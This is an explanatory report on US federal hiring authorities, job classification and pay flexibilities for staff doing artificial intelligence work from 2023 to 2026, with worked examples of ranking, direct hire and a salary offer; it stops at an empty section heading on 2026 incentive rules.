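# US federal hiring authorities and pay flexibilities for artificial intelligence staff, 2023 to 2026

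## How federal hiring works and what the 2023 order asked for

Hiring authorities are the legal routes by which US federal agencies appoint civilian staff. Pay flexibilities are the rules that let an agency pay someone more than the standard rate for a job. Both became part of US policy on artificial intelligence (AI) on 30 October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the development and use of AI. In section 10.2, he set out how the government should recruit people for AI work and gave most of the tasks to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the agency that sets hiring, job classification and pay policy for most of the civil service. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but some of what OPM had done under it remained in place.

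Most of the options OPM later offered were exceptions to the usual process for filling a federal job, and they are hard to judge without knowing that process.

### Competitive and excepted service

Federal law divides civilian employees among the competitive service, the excepted service and the Senior Executive Service, which is made up of top managers. The competitive service is the largest, with about 1.2 million people in September 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025). It dates back to the Pendleton Act of 1883, in which Congress replaced political patronage with open competition. Anyone eligible may apply, and the agency must compare the applicants with one another.

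The excepted service consists of jobs that Congress, the President or OPM has taken out of the competitive service, and it follows its own rules. OPM sorts its exceptions into lettered schedules, with Schedule A for cases in which ordinary examining is impracticable. Agencies that rank excepted-service applicants by score add veterans' points, as in the competitive service.

Direct hire authority lets an agency appoint any qualified applicant after public notice. Because it comes from the statute on competitive examinations, it cannot cover excepted jobs, as OPM's *Direct Hire Authority* page explains. Temporary appointments outside the competitive service need a separate authority. Biden's order directed OPM to address both for AI hiring.

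### From vacancy to first day

Before considering applicants for a competitive job, an agency must approve the vacancy, analyze the job and classify it. Under an order that Trump signed in October 2025, a strategic hiring committee inside the agency must first approve the vacancy. The agency's human resources staff then write or confirm a job analysis, which lists the job's tasks and the competencies (measurable skills, abilities or bodies of knowledge) they require. Following OPM's standards, the staff also classify the job by giving it a title, a grade (which fixes the pay range) and an occupational series (a numbered job family, such as 2210 for information technology specialists or 1550 for computer scientists).

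The announcement goes up on USAJOBS, the government's vacancy website. OPM's regulations require it to include 18 items. The Merit Hiring Plan, a memorandum the White House and OPM issued in May 2025, added four essay questions for jobs at grade 5 and above. One of them is about how the applicant would help advance the President's executive orders and policy priorities.

Once the announcement closes, staff check eligibility (usually citizenship and age) and then the minimum qualifications that OPM sets for each series. Applicants who pass both checks are then rated. For years, applicants rated their own proficiency in a questionnaire, often on a scale of one to five, and their answers became their score. The Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024) reports that 90 percent of open competitive announcements relied solely on such a questionnaire and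 a résumé review. In the Chance to Compete Act of December 2024, Congress ordered a move to technical assessments, and the Merit Hiring Plan barred self-assessment for rating and ranking unless OPM gives permission. The AI recruiting of 2023 and 2024 came before this change, which helps explain why skills-based assessment appears twice among the order's tasks.

Older descriptions of how agencies rank applicants can mislead because the rules changed in 2010 and again in 2025. Under the former "rule of three", a hiring manager chose among the three highest-scoring candidates. From 2010 agencies had to use category rating instead, sorting applicants into groups such as "best qualified" and "qualified" and choosing from the top group. OPM's final rule, *Reinvigorating Merit-Based Hiring Through Candidate Ranking in the Competitive and Excepted Service* (2025), brought back numerical ranking in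 a looser form, the "Rule of Many". It took effect on 7 November 2025, with full compliance due by 9 March 2026, according to the training slides in OPM's *Rule of Many Part 2* (2025). Veronica Hinton's OPM memorandum, *Reinvigorating Merit-Based Hiring through Candidate Ranking* (2026), describes the change as replacing the rule of three, although category rating was in place for the fifteen years in between. OPM's page on direct hire still mentions the rule of three as something that direct hire avoids.

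Sources also differ on whether agencies must use the Rule of Many. The Congressional Research Service reads the Merit Hiring Plan as requiring it. OPM's *Rule of Many Frequently Asked Questions*, which Hinton attached to the January 2026 memorandum, lists both category rating and the Rule of Many as allowed, and only the rule of three as abolished. The OPM text is later and more specific, so it is the safer guide to practice in 2026.

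Under the Rule of Many, the agency scores every applicant, adds veterans' points and refers the highest-ranked candidates to the hiring manager. Before posting the job, it decides whether to limit referrals by a cut-off score based on the assessment, a cut-off based on business needs, a fixed number of candidates or a fixed percentage. It must refer at least three candidates for every vacancy.

Veterans' preference can reorder such a list a good deal. Eligible veterans and some relatives receive 5 or 10 extra points on a passing score, and win ties. Veterans with a service-connected disability of 10 percent or more go to the top whatever their score, except in scientific and professional jobs at grade 9 and above. OPM works through the case of an agency that is filling three program analyst jobs at grade 11 with a cut-off of 95. Six of ten applicants make the list:

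| Place | Assessment score | Points added | Final score | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 10 | 95 | Disabled veteran, moved to the top |
| 2 | 86 | 10 | 96 | 10-point |
| 3 | 96 | 0 | 96 | None |
| 4 | 90 | 5 | 95 | 5-point |
| 5 | 90 | 5 | 95 | 5-point |
| 6 | 95 | 0 | 95 | None |

The first three get the jobs in OPM's example. The applicant with the best assessment score comes third, and the one with the second-best score comes sixth. The agency could choose that sixth candidate over a higher-ranked veteran only by completing a formal "pass over" procedure. The example resembles actual AI hiring because program analyst is one of the job series that Biden's order singled out for it.

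After interviews, the manager selects a candidate, the agency makes an offer, and the new employee can start once the background check and other clearances are complete. The whole hiring process took an average of 101 days in fiscal 2024. OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* (2026) still uses that figure as its baseline and sets a target of 80 days. OPM's *Time-to-Hire data* page measures from when the agency validates a manager's need to the employee's first day, across 24 large agencies. The average is uncertain because, as OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Annual Performance Plan* (2026) acknowledges, complete and reliable government-wide hiring data do not exist.

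For AI hiring, how those days are divided matters more than the total. According to the Federation of American Scientists, 55 of them pass before the candidate accepts an offer and 46 between acceptance and the start date. An authority that removes rating, ranking and veterans' preference can shorten only part of the first period, because the agency must still post the job and check qualifications. The agency must also still complete the background check. In the *Merit Hiring Fact Sheet* (2025), OPM plans to get below 80 days through faster background checks, talent pools and shared certificates, which are lists of already assessed candidates from which several agencies may hire.

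### Grades, steps and the pay ceiling

Most white-collar federal employees, about 1.5 million people, are paid under the General Schedule (GS), which has 15 grades with ten steps each. A bachelor's degree typically qualifies someone for GS-5 and a master's degree for GS-9, according to OPM's *General Schedule* page. Each step is worth about 3 percent of salary. Employees wait one year for each of the first three increases, two years for each of the next three and three years for each of the last three, so moving from step 1 to step 10 normally takes 18 years. New employees usually start at step 1, but an agency may start someone higher because of superior qualifications or a special agency need. Most GS employees also receive locality pay, a percentage increase that varies with what other employers in the area pay.

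OPM's director, Scott Kupor (2025), reminded agencies in *January 2026 Pay Adjustments* that by law a GS salary with locality pay cannot exceed level IV of the Executive Schedule, a separate scale for senior officials. Level IV is $197,200 in 2026. OPM can approve special rates above the normal schedule for occupations that are hard to staff, but its *2025 Annual Review of Special Rates Results* gives the same statutory maximum for those rates, and some are already at that limit. The limit therefore restricts pay in the highest grades and the most expensive cities, where an agency looking for experienced AI engineers would most want to offer more.

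Total pay, including bonuses and incentives, is also capped. For an ordinary GS employee in 2026, the cap is $253,100, so someone already at the salary ceiling can receive at most $55,900 in bonuses and incentives that year.

### The tasks in section 10.2

The whole order contained more than 100 requirements, by the count in GAO's *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. Section 10.2, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), set these deadlines for AI staffing, counted from 30 October 2023:

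| Deadline | Responsible | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 45 days (14 December 2023) | White House science and budget offices | Identify priority mission areas, the most urgent kinds of talent and faster hiring pathways |
| 45 days | White House deputy chief of staff for policy | Convene an AI and Technology Talent Task Force |
| 45 days | OPM and the federal technology talent programs | Draw up plans for rapid recruitment and begin to carry them out |
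| 60 days (29 December 2023) | OPM | Review the need for hiring and workplace flexibility, including government-wide direct hire for AI, and grant direct hire where appropriate |
| 60 days | OPM | Consider authorizing excepted-service appointments for staff to implement the order |
| 90 days (28 January 2024) | OPM | Coordinate a pooled hiring action, in which agencies recruit together, with skills-based assessments |
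| 120 days (27 February 2024) | OPM | Issue guidance on using existing pay flexibilities and incentives for AI and other key technical jobs |
| 180 days (27 April 2024) | OPM | Issue guidance and policy on skills-based hiring; set up a working group of human resources staff and technical recruiters; review the qualifications for senior executives and the competencies for civil engineers |
| 180 days | Task Force | Report to the President on progress, with recommendations |
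| 180 days | Secretary of Defense | Report on gaps in defense AI talent, including obstacles to hiring certain noncitizens |
| 365 days (29 October 2024) | OPM | Bring new senior executive qualifications into use, as appropriate |

The order set no deadline for some duties. It directed OPM to work with the council that oversees personnel vetting on ways to speed up background checks, which are slow and which direct hire does not shorten. It also directed agencies to use every appropriate hiring authority and existing incentive for AI staff, and to write job titles in plain language.

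The order left enough discretion that an agency could meet several of these deadlines without making anyone easier to hire. OPM had only to "consider" excepted-service appointments. It had to complete an evidence-based review of direct hire, but to grant the authority only if it found this justified. The review had to cover at least four series at all GS levels: information technology specialist (2210), computer scientist (1550), computer engineer (0854) and program analyst (0343) with a focus on AI. The pay guidance was to be issued "as appropriate and permitted by law".

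### The Task Force and its three purposes

The Task Force was meant to speed up the hiring and track it. The White House deputy chief of staff for policy, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of Management and Budget convened it. The other members were representatives of OPM, the General Services Administration's technology arm, the Presidential Personnel Office, and the three councils of agencies' chief human capital officers, chief data officers and chief AI officers. The order also provided for members from the agencies' technology talent programs.

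The AI and Tech Talent Task Force reported on 26 April 2024, a day before its deadline. *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024) gives three purposes for the "National AI Talent Surge". The first is to use AI in government, by recruiting people who can assess, pilot and launch applications that improve public services. The second is to regulate AI, which requires technical expertise to write and enforce rules that protect rights, safety and privacy. The third is to support research, by hiring people to build and invest in infrastructure and to oversee federal research and development.

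Such broad purposes require more than programmers. The government uses the term "AI and AI-enabling roles" for jobs whose main duties matter to the successful and responsible use of AI. The Task Force's examples include data scientists, software engineers, economists, sociologists, product managers, civil rights lawyers and technical recruiters. Several of these professions fall outside the four job series that Biden's order required OPM to review for direct hire, though OPM was free to consider others.

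### What OPM had the power to change

OPM had much more power over hiring procedure than over pay. The direct hire statute lets it waive rating, ranking and veterans' preference wherever it finds a severe shortage of candidates or a critical hiring need, and OPM's own regulations let it open excepted-service appointments. But Congress had set the ceiling on GS salaries and special rates, and neither OPM nor an executive order could raise it. Consistent with this limit, Biden's order refers to "existing" pay flexibilities and "current" pay incentives.

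The AI and Tech Talent Task Force wrote that for technical roles "government cannot match private sector compensation". On pay, OPM could only explain to agencies what the law already allowed. This was of some use, since the Federation of American Scientists found that in fiscal 2024, 26 percent of federal hiring managers did not know about the hiring flexibilities open to them and 25 percent did not know about the incentives.

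## Direct hire and temporary appointments for AI work

On 29 December 2023, the day its 60-day deadline expired, OPM issued a memo authorizing government-wide direct hire for technical AI jobs and temporary excepted-service appointments for the staff who would support them. Departments then incorporated the memo into their own rules. The Department of the Interior, for example, issued the personnel bulletin *Hiring Authorities for Advancing Federal Government Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

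### The legal test for direct hire

Congress gave OPM the power to grant this kind of direct hire in the Homeland Security Act of 2002. The provision is 5 U.S.C. 3304(a)(3), and OPM's regulations in 5 CFR part 337 define the two grounds for granting it.

One ground for direct hire is a severe shortage of candidates. Under the regulation, as reprinted by FindLaw, an agency has such a shortage when it has trouble finding people with the required competencies despite extensive recruitment, longer announcement periods and, where they apply, incentives or special pay rates. The other ground is a critical hiring need, which OPM defines as a need to fill jobs because of events such as a national emergency, an environmental disaster or an unusual event, or to carry out a law, "a Presidential directive or Administration initiative".

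OPM relied on critical hiring need, which was much easier to establish than a shortage. An agency that asks OPM for direct hire because of a shortage must document the shortage for every series, grade and location. That would have been hard to do for AI work in late 2023, since two federal fellowship programs had just received more than 2,500 applications for AI and AI-enabling roles in two weeks, by the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's count. An agency that claims a critical need must identify the event or directive behind it, estimate how long it will last and explain why other hiring authorities would not work. Biden's order told OPM to look for such a need and, as a presidential directive, also provided most of the basis for finding one.

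### Which jobs it covers

The AI authority covers the four job series listed in the order, but only at GS-9 and above. The order had called for a review of all grades. Data science and operations research, two other series important for AI work, fall under a separate authority for scientific and technical jobs.

| Job | Series | Grades | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information technology specialist | 2210 | GS-9 to GS-15 | AI, December 2023 |
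| Computer scientist (AI) | 1550 | GS-9 to GS-15 | AI, December 2023 |
| Computer engineer (AI) | 0854 | GS-9 to GS-15 | AI, December 2023 |
| Management and program analyst, with limits | 0343 | GS-9 to GS-15 | AI, December 2023 |
| Data scientist | 1560 | GS-11 to GS-15 | Scientific and technical, 2018 |
| Operations research analyst | 1515 | GS-11 to GS-15 | Scientific and technical, 2018 |

Both authorities run through 31 December 2028 unless OPM ends them sooner. OPM added the last two series in a September 2023 memo, before Biden signed the order (Alder, *OPM authorizes direct hire authority, excepted service appointments*). In September 2024 OPM extended the scientific and technical authority to the same end date as the AI authority but kept its higher starting grade. An agency can therefore use direct hire to fill a GS-9 computer science job with a new master's graduate, but not a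 GS-9 data science job.

The memo changed less for information technology specialists than it seems to. Heads of most agencies could already declare a severe shortage or a critical need in the specialists' job series, 2210, on their own authority, according to the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Direct-Hire Authority Under 5 U.S.C. § 3304* (2021). OPM had also allowed direct hire since 2018 for cybersecurity jobs in series 2210, 1550 and 0854 at GS-12 and above. The memo extended this to AI work with no security element and to three lower grades. It also saved paperwork, because agencies do not have to send OPM a justification before using a government-wide authority.

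Program analysts were the main novelty, but OPM limited their eligibility in a footnote. Analysts in series 0343 ordinarily study how well programs and offices run. To qualify for direct hire, their AI work must involve the "design and development" of systems that use machine learning to create, deliver and maintain algorithms, large language models and the like. The work must also require the technical skills in OPM's July 2023 list of AI competencies. Analysts who would write an agency's AI policy, review its purchases or check its systems for bias do not fit that description, so the agency must hire them through ordinary competition.

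This matters for regulating AI, the second of the Task Force's three purposes, because that work depends on such people. Some other professions on the Task Force's list had separate hiring routes. The scientific and technical authority covers economists and statisticians at GS-11 and above, and attorneys have a standing exception under Schedule A. OPM's government-wide direct hire lists don't include sociologists or technical recruiters.

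### What direct hire waives and what it leaves in place

Direct hire removes ranking and veterans' preference by exempting an agency from sections 3309 to 3318 of title 5. Most other hiring steps still apply. The agency may consider only people who apply while the USAJOBS announcement is open. Displaced federal employees keep their priority for jobs they are qualified to do. The person selected must pass the usual eligibility, qualification and background checks, and the agency must follow the rules on employing relatives. The new employee then serves a year of probation, unless earlier federal service counts toward it.

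The steps that remain under direct hire take time. In 2019 MSPB surveyed agencies' chief human capital officers, and 19 agencies responded. Eight said security clearance delays hindered direct hire at least slightly, and six said the length of the process was a hindrance even without ranking applicants.

Agencies may use the authority for permanent, term or temporary jobs. After public notice, they may also use it to move a qualified person from a time-limited or excepted appointment into a permanent competitive one, for example to keep a technologist whose fellowship is ending. If an agency has sent a written offer by the authority's closing date, it may complete the appointment afterward.

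OPM attached a condition that agencies should select qualified people in roughly the order they applied. MSPB looked for this rule in the direct hire statute, the regulations and OPM's handbook for examiners, and found it in none of them. OPM officials told the Board that they had used some version of it since 2009 in approval letters to individual agencies. OPM also included it in the 2018 memo on scientific and cybersecurity jobs, and repeated it for AI.

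### Four applicants for one job

Suppose an agency has one opening for a GS-12 information technology specialist to work on AI. The passing score on its assessment is 70, and the agency has decided in advance to refer three candidates to the hiring manager. Four people apply, and the last is a veteran entitled to 5 points.

| Applicant | Order of arrival | Assessment score | Points added | Final score | Place in ordinary ranking |
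|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | 64 | 0 | Fails | None |
| B | Second | 82 | 0 | 82 | 3 |
| C | Third | 97 | 0 | 97 | 2 |
| D (veteran) | Fourth | 93 | 5 | 98 | 1 |

Under the Rule of Many, the agency waits for the announcement to close, scores all the applicants, adds D's veterans' preference points, and sends the manager a list with D first, C second and B third. D gets the job unless the agency completes the formal procedure for passing over a veteran.

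Under direct hire, the agency reviews applications in the order they arrive. A doesn't qualify but B does, so the agency can make B an offer without scoring C or D. This saves the time that ranking would have taken, but the agency hires the weakest of the three qualified applicants. If D had applied second, D would have gotten the job just as quickly, without needing the 5 points.

OPM advises agencies that want better people from direct hire to raise the passing score. If the agency in the example sets it at 90, B also fails and C, who has the best assessment score, gets the offer. OPM officials told MSPB that an agency using a well-set passing score might not get its first choice, "but it should always get a good choice". The result depends heavily on the passing score, which the agency must set before it has seen any applicants. If there are few strong applicants, a passing score of 90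 may leave the agency with nobody to hire.

Considering applicants in the order they apply also makes recruiting harder. By the time an agency has reached the people it most wants through professional associations or career fairs, others may have applied through USAJOBS and be ahead of them. OPM suggested that agencies notify professional associations on the day they post the job, as OPM did with bar associations when it recruited administrative law judges.

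### The objections about veterans and merit

Direct hire for AI jobs may put veterans at a disadvantage. MSPB's figures for fiscal 2014 to 2018 predate the AI authority but cover direct hiring under the same legal provision. Veterans made up 22 percent of direct hires, compared with 50 percent of people hired through other competitive procedures. Part of the gap comes from the kinds of jobs involved. Almost two-thirds of direct hires were medical staff, while a third of the veterans hired through the other procedures took clerical, blue-collar and similar jobs, for which agencies seldom use direct hire.

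The mix of jobs does not seem to explain the whole gap, though. MSPB published how each group of veterans was spread across broad job categories, which allows a rough estimate of the veterans' share within a category. Administrative jobs, which include information technology specialists and management analysts, are the category closest to much AI work. In these jobs, veterans were no more than about 30 percent of direct hires and at least 35 percent of other competitive hires, a much smaller gap than the one between 22 and 50 percent.

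OPM defends hiring qualified applicants in order of arrival partly because it stops managers from passing over a veteran for a candidate they prefer. This reasoning holds only if agencies follow the rule, because direct hire otherwise lets managers choose freely, without ranking or veterans' preference. MSPB found signs that many agencies did not follow it. Seventeen of the 19 agencies used structured interviews for direct hire jobs, and 15 of them said that direct hire helped them hire the *most* qualified candidates, which is hard to do while taking the first who passes. A couple of human resources staff in MSPB's focus groups said that managers could use direct hire to "get around" veterans' preference.

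A second objection is that an agency that stops at the first qualified applicant has not considered relative ability. Under the first of the merit principles that Congress wrote into law in 1978, selection should depend solely on "relative ability, knowledge, and skills". OPM replied that direct hire is for emergencies and for candidates so rare that an agency must hire them as it finds them. MSPB accepted that this was the law's purpose, but thought comparing applicants, as agencies were doing, was closer to the spirit of the merit principle than what OPM's rule required.

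OPM's argument suits nursing, where agencies made 86 percent of competitive appointments through direct hire in those years and a second qualified applicant may never appear. It suits AI work less well, because OPM had found an urgent need for AI staff without finding a shortage, and many people were applying. When there are many candidates and their skills vary widely, agencies lose more by not comparing them. Within the same occupation, MSPB found no clear difference between direct hires and others in how many left within three years, which is some reason not to be too alarmed. But retention is an indirect measure of quality, and MSPB had no better one.

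OPM has since told agencies to use validated assessments for direct hires too (*Guidance on Use of Hiring Assessments when Utilizing Direct Hire Authority*, 2026). It also expects the Rule of Many to make agencies less reliant on direct hire, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov.

### How agencies record a direct hire

OPM reserved the right to ask agencies how they were using the AI authority, and said it would periodically decide whether continued use was justified. For each appointment, agencies must enter two codes on the personnel form, AYM for direct hire in general and BAJ for the AI authority. In principle, anyone with access to the personnel data can count the appointments made under the AI authority by searching for BAJ.

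Such a count would miss some AI hires. Data scientists and operations researchers have a different code, BAH, which also covers civil engineers, actuaries and fishery biologists. AI specialists hired under the cybersecurity authority have yet another code.

### Temporary appointments under Schedule A

The memo's second authority comes from a catch-all clause of Schedule A that covers temporary and part-time positions for which OPM decides that ordinary examining is impracticable. OPM limited it to people who would help an agency carry out Biden's order, and excluded technical AI jobs such as machine learning engineer. GovExec's *OPM authorizes hiring flexibilities for AI* quotes the memo's examples: staff "needed to assess AI capacity, conduct workforce studies, onboard AI technical staff" and meet directives specific to the agency.

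Under the memo, agencies may ignore veterans' preference when filling permanent technical jobs but must apply it when filling short-term support jobs.

An appointment lasts up to one year, and the agency may renew it once for up to another year. This matches the general rule in *Excepted Service*, part of the online federal regulations (eCFR), which limits temporary Schedule A service to 24 months unless OPM approves more in rare circumstances such as a major reorganization. An agency also may not fill a job with another temporary appointee if temporary appointees have already held it for two of the previous three years.

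The AI and Tech Talent Task Force, however, wrote in its April 2024 report to the President that agencies could use these appointments "for up to four years". No known OPM action explains the longer term. A summary that OPM (2024) issued that November still called the positions temporary, which under the regulations means appointments of a year or less. The Task Force may have confused the limit with the four-year one in Schedule A's clause on fellowships, but this is a guess. GovExec also understood the limit to be two years, and given this evidence an agency would have been unwise to promise a four-year appointment.

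### After the order's revocation

Both authorities were due to last through 2028, and both were justified by Executive Order 14110, which Trump revoked in January 2025. In July 2026 OPM still listed the direct hire authority as available, with the same job series, grades and closing date, and still described it as "in support of EO 14110".

Revoking the order removed the directive on which OPM had based the critical need, but it did not automatically end the AI direct hire authority. Under the regulation, as published by the Government Printing Office (GPO, 2011), OPM "will terminate or modify" a direct hire authority once it determines that the shortage or critical need has gone. A new administration's own AI initiative could support a critical need equally well. Agencies can keep using the authority until OPM acts.

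The Schedule A authority is in a weaker position. Its residual clause was still in force in July 2026, but agencies can use it only for positions that OPM has decided belong under it. In December 2023, OPM made that decision only for work that implemented the order. Because the order is no longer in effect, new appointments probably don't qualify, although no published OPM statement settles the question. Agencies may have been able to let existing appointees finish their terms, but even someone appointed in the order's last week and renewed for the full second year would have to leave by January 2027.

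## How AI jobs are defined, assessed and paid

An agency must decide that a job counts as an AI job before it can use direct hire to fill it as one. That decision also affects the test applicants take, and the job's grade determines most of the salary. Congress asked OPM for rules on these matters almost three years before President Biden signed his executive order on AI.

### The job series OPM decided not to create

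Congress passed the AI in Government Act in December 2020 as part of a spending law. The act required OPM to identify the skills and competencies needed for AI jobs, and to either create an occupational series for AI or update an existing one. OPM also had to estimate how many AI employees each agency had and forecast how many each would need in two and five years.

OPM began by publishing competencies for AI work in July 2023. It listed 43 general ones, which are useful in many occupations, and 14 technical ones. The technical list includes AI and machine learning, modeling and simulation, data extraction and transformation, and mathematics and statistics. It also includes "political savvy" and "emotional intelligence", according to Federal News Network's *OPM takes first step to identify what federal employees need to know*. OPM ran a validation survey in 2024 and issued a competency model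 and guidance on classifying AI jobs on 29 April.

OPM did not create an AI series or revise existing ones, although Congress had asked for one or the other. It concluded that either change would limit agencies' freedom to design jobs around their missions. Hinton (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Classification Policy and Talent Acquisition Guidance*, reported that agencies already did AI work in 29 series, most commonly information technology (2210), program analysis (0343) and data science (1560). Hinton wrote that the guidance met the Act's requirements, but that interprets the law loosely.

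The practical case for OPM's choice not to create an AI job series is stronger than the legal one. A health scientist who builds models from public health data needs to know public health first, and should probably stay in a health series. But without an AI series, no single job code identifies the government's AI employees, which makes them hard to count.

### What counts as AI work

OPM gave agencies a definition of AI work and a test for identifying AI jobs, rather than a separate occupational series. AI work means designing and developing systems that rely on machine learning and language processing. Program analysts must meet much the same standard for direct hire. A job qualifies if its duties fit the definition, the employee performs them regularly and for at least about 25 percent of their time, and the agency would require AI skills when hiring for it.

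OPM lets an agency add "(AI)" to an official job title only if the employee does AI work the majority of the time. Someone who spends 30 percent of the week on machine learning meets OPM's test for doing AI work but cannot have "(AI)" in the title.

The definition also fits poorly with OPM's examples. Hinton's list of AI roles includes a risk and ethics specialist, an adoption specialist who helps staff use AI tools, and an attorney who advises on technology and cybersecurity. None of them designs or develops systems, although Hinton wrote that all AI positions must match the definition. A human resources office could reasonably decide that the risk and ethics specialist is or is not an AI position. Employees who only use AI in their work, such as an accountant who uses a chatbot, are easier to classify because their occupation stays the same.

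### From duties to series, title and grade

When an agency needs someone to design, code, test and debug AI applications, its classifier first confirms that the job belongs under the General Schedule, then identifies the most important subject knowledge the work requires. For this job, that is software development, which points to series 2210. The official title is Information Technology Specialist (APPSW/AI), where APPSW stands for applications software. If the right series were unclear, the classifier would also consider why the job exists, what the office does and which series would attract the best-qualified applicants.

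The grade comes from a points system. Hinton worked through this job and a harder one in data management:

| Factor | Applications software and AI | Data management and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge required | 1,250 | 1,550 |
| Supervisory controls | 450 | 450 |
| Guidelines | 450 | 450 |
| Complexity | 225 | 325 |
| Scope and effect | 225 | 325 |
| Contacts and their purpose | 180 | 180 |
| Physical demands and work environment | 10 | 10 |
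| Total | 2,790 | 3,290 |
| Grade | GS-12 | GS-13 |

The data management job is one grade higher because it requires deeper knowledge and the work is more complex and affects more people. None of the factors measures what other employers pay, so an agency cannot give this job a higher grade on the basis of a shortage of AI engineers, however severe.

Jobs that span more than one occupational series are harder to classify. Federal rules separate "professional" series, such as data science, from others, such as program analysis, and agencies cannot classify a job that mixes the two types as interdisciplinary. OPM called such AI jobs "multidisciplinary" instead, but acknowledged that its classification manuals did not yet cover the term.

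Michael Boyce, the director of the AI Corps at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), complained that technologists do not recognize the title "IT specialist". A machine learning engineer may well overlook a job with that title. Agencies must use the official title on official documents such as position descriptions and personnel forms, but the law lets them use any other title for internal administration or "public convenience". An agency could apparently recruit a "machine learning engineer" and record the hire as an information technology specialist, so agencies could fix much of this problem themselves.

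### From job analysis to test

An agency that uses OPM's competency model must still do its own job analysis to show which competencies the job needs. For the GS-12 job, it might link preparing training data to *data extraction and transformation*, and building and checking models to *AI and machine learning*. The agency can make a competency a selective factor, which every applicant must have, or a quality ranking factor, which raises an applicant's rating.

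The agency then chooses a test for each competency. In a work sample, applicants could clean a messy data set and fit a model to it. In a structured interview, with the same questions and scoring for everyone, the agency could test how well applicants explain the results to people with little technical background, which is also part of the GS-12 job.

Biden's order asked for "skills-based hiring" so that people with nontraditional academic backgrounds could get AI jobs. Under the April 2024 guidance, this means setting a required proficiency level for each competency at each grade and measuring it with a validated test (one shown to relate to the job). An applicant who falls short on any required competency is disqualified, regardless of their other results. An agency that requires too many competencies can therefore lose an excellent programmer who falls short on a minor competency.

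Under the guidance, agencies still had to apply the existing minimum qualifications for the job's series, usually education, experience or a combination of the two. They also had to assess AI competencies.

### The standards of 2026

OPM went further on 13 April 2026, when it rewrote the classification and qualification standards for series 2210 and based both on competencies. *Federal Workforce Competency Initiative* (Kupor, 2026) reports that in 2024 OPM surveyed more than 24,000 federal employees and supervisors about 84 competencies. Under the new standards, classifiers use competencies to decide a job's series and grade, and agencies use them to decide who qualifies and what to test. The rewrite is the closest OPM has come to updating a series for AI, as Congress asked in 2020, although the new standards cover information technology as a whole.

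The new standards contain no degree requirements, as Nextgov/FCW's *OPM cuts degree requirements for government tech jobs in new standards* (2026) reported. Information technology specialists could already qualify through experience, so the larger change is that years of experience no longer suffice. In OPM's *Merit Matters*, Kupor gave the example of a software developer who used to tick a box claiming expertise in the programming language Perl and must now take a coding test.

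The AI direct hire authority also covers computer scientists and computer engineers, who have separate standards with their own requirements for college study. OPM planned to review more than 600 job classifications, and Kupor expected the review to take over a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Team Scraps College Degrees for Hundreds of Federal Jobs* (2026).

Under OPM's July 2026 target, agencies must assess every external hire, including direct hires, by more than a self-rating. A single structured interview would presumably be enough. The target still matters for direct hire because OPM tells agencies to take qualified people roughly in the order they apply. Agencies don't rank applicants after the qualifying test, so selection depends almost entirely on that test.

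### Which pay decisions agencies can make alone

OPM issued its pay guidance, *Pay Flexibility, Incentive Pay, and Leave and Workforce Flexibility Programs* (Ahuja, 2024), on 27 February 2024, the day it was due. Ahuja, then OPM's director, listed powers that agencies already had and explained how to combine them. The guidance created no new powers and provided no money, so agencies had to pay for any offer out of their own budgets. Because the powers come from other laws and regulations, they outlasted Biden's order. Hinton (2025) reminded agencies of them in December 2025 in *Human Resources Flexibilities for Recruiting and Retaining Information Technology, Cyber, Artificial Intelligence*.

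In February 2024 the division of power was as follows:

| Flexibility | Limit | Who approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment or relocation incentive | 25 percent of annual salary for each year of agreed service, up to four years | Agency |
| Retention incentive | 25 percent of salary for an individual, 10 percent for a group | Agency |
| Higher starting salary | Step 10 of the grade | Agency |
| Student loan repayment | $10,000 a year, $60,000 in all | Agency |
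| Faster vacation accrual | Credit for relevant work outside government | Agency |
| Special rates for a group of jobs | Level IV of the Executive Schedule | OPM |
| Critical position pay | Level I of the Executive Schedule | OPM |
| Waiver of the normal incentive limits | 50 percent in place of 25 or 10 | OPM |

To pay a recruitment or relocation incentive, an agency must show that the job is hard to fill. Ahuja advised that if OPM has approved direct hire for the job, the agency can cite that approval as sufficient evidence. This reasoning is a little odd for AI jobs, because OPM based direct hire on an urgent need and had not found a shortage of candidates. Citing the approval saves agencies paperwork for the engineers and computer scientists whom the authority covers, but an agency that wants to pay an incentive to an AI policy analyst must make the case itself.

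Ahuja also recommended telework and remote work to attract people from other parts of the country, but that advice is largely out of date. In January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to end remote work arrangements and bring employees back to the office full time, with exemptions decided by agency heads, so an agency can no longer count on remote work to make up for a lower salary.

### One offer, worked through

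Suppose the agency finds a candidate for its GS-12 job in Washington. The 2026 salary runs from about $102,400 at step 1 to about $133,100 at step 10. Because of the candidate's superior qualifications, the agency offers step 6, about $119,500. It adds a recruitment incentive of 25 percent a year, payable in two installments under a two-year service agreement. It also repays $10,000 of the candidate's federal student loans each year.

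| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $119,500 | $119,500 | $122,900 |
| Recruitment incentive | $29,900 | $29,900 | $0 |
| Student loan repayment | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | $159,400 | $159,400 | $132,900 |

The first-year total is 56 percent more than the salary at step 1, and the agency can offer all of it without asking OPM. In the third year the employee moves up to step 7, but the incentive has ended, so the total falls by $26,500 (not counting any general pay raise). The agency could then pay a retention incentive of up to 25 percent if it judges the employee likely to leave the government. Ahuja pointed out that the employee doesn't need an outside job offer to qualify.

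An employee who receives loan repayment must serve at least three years or pay back the whole amount.

A waiver would double the incentive rate to 50 percent, so the same two-year agreement could pay about $119,500, a full year's salary. That is the legal maximum with or without a waiver, but without one an agency can reach it only through a four-year agreement.

For the best-paid staff, the cap on total pay is the first limit to apply. Under a waiver, an agency could award a one-year incentive of $98,600 to an employee at the 2026 salary ceiling of $197,200, but it could pay only $55,900 of that in the same calendar year and would have to defer the rest.

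### The 2026 rule on incentives

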